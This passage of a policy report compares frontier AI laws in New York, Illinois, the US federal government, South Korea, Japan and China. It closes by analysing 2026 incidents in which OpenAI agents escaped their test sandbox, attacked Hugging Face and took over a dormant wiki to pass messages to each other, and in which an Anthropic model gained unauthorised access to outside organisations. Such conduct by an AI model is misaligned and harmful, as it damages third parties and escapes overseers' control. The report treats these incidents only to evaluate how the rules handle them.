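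The legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The final law has no audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes this to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". The maximum fines also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

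New York's amended RAISE Act is very close to California's SB 53. Both laws have the same scope and place the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In both states, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, though it may redact trade secrets and security details. A company can therefore probably use the same documents in both states.

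New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company that has already reported an incident to New York gains little by delaying its report to California, so the shorter deadline may become the national one in practice. But it applies only to incidents that qualify for reporting. California's officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify, and if New York's officials take a similar view of such cases, they may not receive a report at all.

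The bigger difference is that the act creates a regulator, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will receive developers' reports, assess large developers and publish a report every year. It can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), whereas California officials can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions. If developers promise little more than "appropriate" testing in their frameworks, the New York office might be able to specify what frameworks must contain without a new statute, although companies would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond the act's text.

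The RAISE Act's penalties are unlikely to worry a large developer. A company that fails to give the office the required disclosures about its business owes $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki, so a year's delay would cost $365,000. Only the state attorney general can sue for the larger fines, which apply to missed reports and false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. CSIS found that RAISE, unlike most comparable schemes, has no whistleblower protections.

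### Illinois and the first required audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The Act adds stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and bars cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

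Illinois also requires outside audits, which no other American state does. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The duty to have a framework also takes effect then, according to Wilson Sonsini.

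| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No, but the company must disclose any use of outside evaluators | No, with the same disclosure | Yes, every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
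| Who can sue for fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The Illinois deadline in the table comes from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which described the version of the bill that the legislature passed. As in California, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if someone may be in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

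An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. Audits should expose skipped tests that outsiders cannot see. They also give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague, because an auditor is more likely to find a broken promise if it was specific.

It is also unclear how well anyone can do these audits yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected to a federal plan proposed by OpenAI because third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, it argued, depend on methods "that do not yet exist". An Illinois auditor can fairly easily confirm that a test took place, but judging whether the test was any good is much harder. The extra year before audits begin leaves some time to work out how to do that. Michigan legislators have also proposed mandatory audits, but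 CSIS judged their bill far from passage and thought it might lose the audit requirement, as California's did.

OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the industry's lobbying campaign against SB 315, according to NYU Stern. They may have judged annual audits of their own promises to be affordable, and rivals that document less would have to do more work to comply.

### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government learns about unreleased models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. CSIS reported that by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers to evaluate their models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. CAISI's testers examine what the models can do and what this means for national security. Meta was not among the five, and no statute required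 it to sign an agreement.

Anthropic's Mythos model made the White House more interested in testing models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos's release after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order under which future models would go through a process and reach the public only after being "proven safe".

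An earlier draft of President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 reportedly asked developers to give the government access for up to 90 days before release. The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May, after the president worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and the signed order cut the period to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no requirement for a licence, permit or approval, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

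The public will learn little from these tests. The order has the National Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker, which is a good reason for secrecy. But secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing the government's results with the company's, or from finding out whether a test ever delayed a release.

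A developer can legally decline a voluntary test, but it may not feel free to, because it now knows that the government can restrict a model by other means. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Representative Ted Lieu, who has proposed a law requiring a shutdown mechanism, argues that the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" because it had no power designed for the purpose (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*).

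The administration has also returned to voluntary agreements with AI companies, which the Biden White House used in 2023. On 29 September 2026, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The accord contained no dates or penalties. A task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, then told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

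On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Reviews by company boards and standards for controlling models are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), but outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, while most of the 2023 commitments could not be checked in this way.

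### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could pass a law that overrides much of the state legislation, known as preemption. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the main budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Later that year, House Republicans considered putting a moratorium in the annual defence bill but pulled back, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

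President Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. Because an order cannot repeal a state statute, this one creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal funding, including broadband grants, from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The threat did not stop New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace "cumbersome" state laws.

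The most detailed attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft could have displaced all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have given CAISI a statutory basis, which the centre still lacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but "net-negative as written" because it would override state laws.

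A Senate draft reported in September would have gone further, both by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, and by overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that by October its negotiators, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, seemed far from a deal. Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft, which leaked. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

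None of these attempts has succeeded in Congress, and the state laws stand. The three leading bills of December 2026 would all let states set stronger rules.

### Three bills, none of them law

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of the three bills is law. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what happens if the government does nothing.

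The FRONTIER Act is closest to the states' disclosure model. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, with duties that vary by developer size and cover risk frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports. Its definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's thresholds for casualties and damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed and added a risk category for AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so on the scale from pledge to approval it ranks with laws that require developers to publish a framework and follow it, although it would also let the government block a model.

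The SAFE AI Act would let the government decide what AI developers must do. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A company could apparently still sell a model unless the Commerce Secretary intervened, so the bill does not quite require approval before release.

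Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is among the strictest proposals because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the checking, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the current system is officially voluntary.

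Hashim and colleagues nevertheless call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, because it would cover development and internal use as well as release. They mainly criticize its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, after the first Illinois audits are due to begin. Some delay is hard to avoid if the evaluation methods do not exist yet.

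Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic control of the next Congress should help Schiff and Trahan, but any bill will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### One national rule or several state ones

The usual argument for a single national rule is that companies cannot sensibly comply with 50 different ones. President Trump's December order adds that start-ups would suffer most, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Obernolte and Trahan argued for one clear framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Frazier told a House subcommittee in 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly" state laws could stall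 AI development and end the country's lead. *AI Policy Contagion*, from R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, counts more than 1,500 state bills touching on AI and warns that the worst ideas spread fastest.

Much of this applies to state AI bills in general but far less to the three frontier laws. Most of their duties don't apply to start-ups, and large developers face nearly the same text in all three. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said RAISE "harmonizes directly with existing rules". The law firm Crowell & Moring goes further in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calling the three laws "essentially a national framework". Dunne (2026), at George Washington University, thinks the states coordinated on purpose, with California supplying transparency, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits.

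Supporters of state action also doubt that Congress would adequately replace the state laws it overrode. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the 2025 moratorium, arguing that Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it did not justify overriding the states. Steinhauser and Bullock object to what Congress is offering in return for overriding the states, so a strong enough federal law could presumably change their minds. Jacobs and her co-sponsors avoid this trade by making federal law "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

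CSIS argues instead that states are useful test beds. It says Congress can learn both from the strictest proposals, such as SB 1047, which failed, and from the moderate ones that passed. The states have certainly supplied legislative wording, as the FRONTIER Act's definition shows, but they are less useful for finding out which rules make companies safer. A developer has one set of engineers and one release process for the whole country, so nobody will be able to compare its conduct in Illinois with its conduct in California. Closer agreement between state laws is the best answer to the complaint about a patchwork, but it also leaves fewer differences to learn from.

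The agreement may not last. In November 2026 California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If California enacts them and the other two states do not, large developers will have a much stronger argument that state laws are diverging. Illinois legislators already accepted a version of that argument within their own state when they denied Chicago the power to write its own AI rules.

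## South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea, Japan and China all have companies that train large AI models, but their governments have concentrated on different problems. South Korea has a law that singles out the largest systems, with small fines that the government has mostly suspended for now. Japan's law has no fines. China tightly controls what public chatbots and image generators produce, and leaves catastrophic risk mainly to voluntary guidance.

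### South Korea's rules for the largest systems

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Besides supporting the AI industry, the act regulates the labelling of AI-generated content, "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending, and the safety of high-performance AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

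The safety duties are in Article 32. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces them partly to SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed. A company responsible for a covered system must:

- identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life;
- set up a risk management system that monitors safety accidents and responds to them;
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

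The article leaves the details to the ministry. A draft notice from September 2025 would have required a company to make its first submission within three months of confirmation that its system was covered, and to make another every year. The company would also have had a month to report a material change or a new risk, and seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The ministry may have changed these deadlines in the final version.

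A presidential decree defines which systems are covered. A system must meet all three of its tests, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explained for the news site ZDNet Korea in November:

1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

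The first test is the easiest to apply. Under the other two, a company could argue that a model from two years ago is no longer state of the art, or that its safeguards keep the danger small. The European Commission has ruled out the safeguards argument under its own law, but it is unclear whether the Korean ministry would do the same. According to Park, the decree applies to AI systems in general and not only to general-purpose models, which makes it wider than the American state laws in that respect.

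### Whether any model is covered

No Korean model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Park wrote in early 2026, but a few American ones probably had. Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, though Park calls such figures speculative. Korea's strictest duties therefore apply only to foreign companies for now, if to any.

The ministry does not appear to have named any model as covered. However, OpenAI or xAI could have filed a risk assessment in Seoul without outsiders knowing, because Article 32 requires companies to report to the minister but not to publish anything.

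Since the likely targets are abroad, the act also requires large foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative whom the ministry can contact. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary for American exporters by the US International Trade Administration, this applies to companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea.

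### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. That is about $20,000 at the exchange rate in the American summary, a fiftieth of California's maximum. Grounds for a fine include failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on AI and ignoring a ministry order to suspend or correct something. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore probably receive an order first and be fined only if it disobeyed.

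A $20,000 fine is negligible for a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. An order to suspend a service is a more serious threat, because the company could lose its Korean customers until it complied.

In 2025 one member of South Korea's National Assembly proposed delaying enforcement of the act by three years. The bill failed, but the ministry then announced a grace period of at least one year, ending no earlier than January 2027. During this period it will generally neither investigate companies nor fine them, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions, Asia News Network reported.

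The EU also had a year without fines, and training summaries were still missing when it ended. There is no obvious reason to expect better compliance in Korea. The ministry is not investigating, so a lack of cases in 2026 is not evidence that companies are complying.

### What Korean companies are struggling with

The ministry runs a help desk for companies that are unsure what the act requires. It had received 461 online queries by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 concerned high-impact AI, together 71% of the total. One would expect this distribution, since the act's labelling rules apply to every company with a chatbot, while its safety article applies to only a handful of foreign models.

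A company may label its AI-generated output visibly or with hidden, machine-readable data. If it uses hidden data, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics say this notice defeats most of the purpose of a hidden label.

High-impact AI raises the more basic problem of whom the law protects. Park gives the example of a developer that makes hiring software, a start-up that resells it, and a company that uses it to choose among applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the hiring company both have duties to protect the applicants. The Korean ministry's guidelines treat the hiring company as a "user", so the developer and the reseller must protect the hiring company, and the applicants are mostly left out.

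In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a similar gap at a seminar in Seoul (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A bank that builds its own AI to screen loans could say that it provides customers with loans, not AI. On that reading, the bank is not an AI business and does not have to tell applicants that AI screened them. Kang said the act should rule out this reading, though she did not claim it was correct. The ministry's guidelines seem to make the reading easier to defend, since they exclude companies that use AI internally to produce their own services.

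The guidelines also narrow the high-impact category. The ministry has said that few current uses other than highly automated driverless cars count as high-impact, and that the rules are aimed at future risks. According to Park, officials did this to reduce the burden on industry without amending the statute. They left the safety duties for the largest systems mostly unchanged because so few developers have to meet them.

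Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors consider the existing provisions for such models inadequate, although Article 32 had been in force for only six months. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

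Officials will also need the capacity to assess what companies send them. The science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI capability and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won, or about $20 million, on AI safety and trust, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. In August 2026 the government announced another voluntary measure, a set of national AI ethics principles. Experts told Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, that the principles were closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules.

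### Japan's law without penalties

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The act requires companies only to cooperate with national and local government policies. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), this includes following guidelines and taking part in official surveys. A company that refuses faces no legal penalty.

Japan's government can still put pressure on companies, mostly through Article 16. The article provides for the government to investigate cases in which AI has caused harm and to give guidance to the businesses involved, according to an outline by the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025). If a company does not meet its obligations, the government can advise it to change course and then publish what happened, including the company's name where it considers this necessary (Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*). While parliament was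 debating the bill, the government said it would issue guidance to businesses that used AI maliciously and might name harmful AI systems in public warnings.

The duty is therefore hard to place on the scale from pledge to approval. It is a legal obligation, but a company that breaks it faces roughly the same consequence as one that breaks a pledge, which is damage to its reputation. However, a ministry can gather the facts and announce the breach, whereas the White House and Seoul commitments left that to journalists and campaigners. This should work reasonably well on a large company that sells to Japanese banks and government offices, but badly on the anonymous maker of an app for sexual deepfakes, who has no reputation to lose. The Diet evidently saw this problem, because both chambers followed the act with a non-binding resolution urging stronger measures against deepfakes, according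 to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

Japan chose a voluntary approach mainly for economic reasons. Japanese companies had been slow to adopt AI and investors slow to fund it, and the government wanted to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes the lack of strict rules and penalties as deliberate, because the government feared such measures would discourage investment and experimentation. The approach also fits Japan's diplomacy, since Japan started the Hiroshima process, which is voluntary too.

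Under the act, the government has so far mostly organised itself and issued guidance. The prime minister chairs a new AI Strategic Headquarters that includes every cabinet member, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. In December 2025 the government approved guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI and, four days later, a national plan for AI. In March 2026, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL, two ministries updated their guidelines for businesses to explicitly cover AI agents and AI that controls physical machines.

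The plan may do more than the guidelines to manage severe risks. According to TIMEWELL, it aims to expand Japan's AI Safety Institute, which develops methods for testing models, to about 200 people, five times as many as the EU's AI Office had working on AI safety. An institute of that size could learn a lot about a model if the developer gave it access, and developers are at least supposed to cooperate under the act.

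Outsiders can't easily tell how often officials have used Article 16 against a particular company, because officials can give guidance in private and the act lets them decide whether to publish. A ministry could persuade a developer by telephone to fix a dangerous product without leaving any public record. This makes it hard for supporters or critics of the Japanese approach to show whether it works.

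### How China controls public services

China has no general AI statute. A group of scholars drafted one in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted. Instead, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has joined other agencies in issuing binding rules for particular uses. These cover recommendation algorithms (since March 2022), deepfakes (since January 2023), public generative AI services (since August 2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (since September 2025).

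China's rules on generative AI apply to services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Most public chatbots seem to qualify. The provider must complete a security assessment and file its service through the regulator's local office. Once the product is live, it must prominently display the model's name and filing number.

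A company whose app calls someone else's model over the internet only has to register, a lighter procedure than filing, as long as that model has already been filed. If the company fine-tunes the model or runs its own copy, it has to file, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market.

China's requirement is formally only a filing, but it looks a lot like approval before release, the most binding arrangement on the scale. The regulator can take down a service that has not completed the filing, so a company has to satisfy officials to stay online.

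The regulator publishes running totals. The figures below come from AppInChina, Digital Policy Alert, Cui (2025) in *China Daily*, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| By the end of | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
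| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

These totals show that companies take the duty seriously, which no one can yet establish for Article 32 in Korea. But they include only services that completed the process, so they don't show how many companies the regulator turned away or what it made the others change. They are also a poor guide to how many advanced models China has, because they count services, many of them small.

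Penalties in China are harder to count than filings. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the regulator may remove unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, particularly those with many users or illegal content. The guide describes one criminal case, the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content that its AI generated. Companion services that imitate humans must undergo a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as a million registered users, and app stores must check their compliance. In late 2025 the regulator acted against content that lacked a visible label or a hidden one, and against AI impersonations of public figures in live-streamed sales, and its Shanghai office ran a separate enforcement campaign (Bird & Bird's *China TMT*).

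All these cases concern what a service shows its users. The legal triggers have a similar focus, since they depend on influence over public opinion or on the number of users, whereas a law aimed at catastrophe would more naturally use compute or dangerous capabilities. Developers have to put even a small public chatbot through the process, but apparently not a far more capable model that they use only in their own laboratories.

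### What Chinese developers have promised about severe risks

China has official guidance on severe AI risks. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework lists loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI. It recommends measures to developers but has no penalties of its own.

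In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, also signed voluntary safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They agreed to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and research frontier safety. These commitments resemble the White House commitments of 2023 more than the Seoul commitments of 2024, because the companies did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if a model crossed one.

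The three Chinese developers that did make that promise in Seoul were all missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025. The most detailed Chinese document of this kind came from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. This framework sets out warning levels and red lines for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

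A company may test for these dangers without disclosing it. But Chinese developers have less reason to publish than American ones, which California can fine for not publishing a framework. The Chinese filing process gives companies a reason to satisfy the regulator, and anything they may tell it about severe risks is not made public.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and finds in its own tests that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

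In South Korea the company would very probably have to assess the danger, reduce it and report to the minister. If it did nothing, the ministry could order it to act and, once the grace period is over, fine it about $20,000 for disobeying. In Japan officials could ask about the tests, advise the company to fix the problem and tell the public if it refused. In China the company could not safely offer the chatbot to the public before completing the security assessment and the filing. Those procedures would give officials a chance to stop the release, but the rules focus on content, and officials might not hear about the weapons test unless the company raised it.

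The order changes if the danger is a fake video of a politician, made with a much smaller model. China is the strictest of the three here, because it requires both a visible and a hidden label and has taken action over missing labels. Korea also requires a label that people can recognise, though the ministry is not yet enforcing the rule in ordinary cases. Japan would again rely on guidance, or on whatever other law the video broke.

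If the company kept its dangerous chatbot for internal use, the Chinese filing rules would apparently not apply. Korea's act covers businesses that provide AI to others, so the company could use the same argument as Kang's bank. The duty to cooperate under Japan's act would probably still apply, since that act also covers companies that use AI in their own business. However, the company would not be fined for ignoring it.

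## The agent incidents of summer 2026 as a test of the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on those models left the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. Constantin reported a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

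Neither company had told its models to attack outsiders. Both had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, and both do business in California. The incidents therefore make it possible to compare how voluntary commitments, European law and American law deal with harm done by a model during its developer's own tests.

### How the incidents became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without help, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only days after the intrusion that its own tests were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and said so publicly on 21 July. No law forced OpenAI to make that announcement, but Hugging Face had at least partly prompted it by publishing an account of the intrusion and trying to identify the attacker.

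The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders might otherwise never have noticed the incident. Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents of their own only after OpenAI had done so. The public learned from Reuters, months later, that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in May and used it to pass messages to each other.

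On 26 August OpenAI published a long technical report on the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published an independent assessment the same day.

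OpenAI let these investigators in voluntarily and set the terms. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, which are the questions that matter most in deciding whether it had been careless. Even so, OpenAI disclosed more than any statute clearly required.

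Other developers may have had similar incidents and said nothing. KQED pointed out in July that no rule requires them to tell the public. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law that would make companies publish what their engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did.

### Promises that covered internal testing

The White House commitments covered testing before release and listed hacking among the risks to test for. OpenAI was running such a test when its agents attacked another company, so on a literal reading it was keeping its promise. The eight commitments set out which dangers to look for but left companies to decide how to contain the model during testing.

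The Seoul commitments were broader because the promise to manage risks effectively also applies while a model is in development. A multi-day attack on a third party is hard to describe as effective risk management. But the Seoul text sets no standard for containment, so a company could reply that it had taken reasonable care and had not foreseen the attack.

In its code, the G7 asks organisations to share incident information with other developers, governments and the public. OpenAI and Anthropic did this to a considerable extent. Since the code sets no deadline, even the late disclosure of the German wiki does not clearly breach it.

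OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework was more specific. California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI broke its promise in that framework to set up continuous, robust monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a partly AI-written summary of the complaint. OpenAI has acknowledged missing earlier signals, and Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. Both facts fit the allegation but do not prove it, because a company can run a serious monitoring system that still misses things.

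Switching off the filters did not breach any of these promises. The Code of Practice calls for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, and a hacking test with the filters on would mostly have measured the filters. With them off, however, safety depends much more on isolating the test environment. In a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), several state attorneys general complained that the company had "failed to confirm" that its isolated environment was isolated. This is probably the simplest criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but none of the promises made to governments in 2023 and 2024 explicitly called for that check.

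### What OpenAI reported to the EU

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission about the German wiki, but he would not say when the report arrived (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

The date matters because the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the agents had taken over the wiki in the spring. Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI would have had five or 15 days from first reasonably suspecting its model's involvement, depending on how the incident is classed. A report filed after the story broke would be months late if OpenAI understood in May what its agents had done, but might have been on time if it worked this out only in August or September. OpenAI has admitted that it noticed irregular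 activity in May, but that activity may have been something else.

OpenAI's filing also does not mean it accepts that the Act covers its internal tests. The Commission states in its template for these reports that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A cautious company would file whenever in doubt.

Whether OpenAI also had to report the attack on Hugging Face depends on the Act's exemption for testing before release, which is disputed. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules, though he considers it the most consequential AI security incident to date. OpenAI says the attack was driven mainly by an internal research model that it never placed on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could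 have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's first statement weakens that defence. It listed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" as the models involved in the attack, which implies that Sol itself was not a pre-release model. If Sol was already on the market in Europe at the time of the attack, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had to report Sol's involvement, whatever the status of the other model. OpenAI would probably answer that it was still running a development test, and that the customers' version of Sol, with its filters on, was not involved in the attack.

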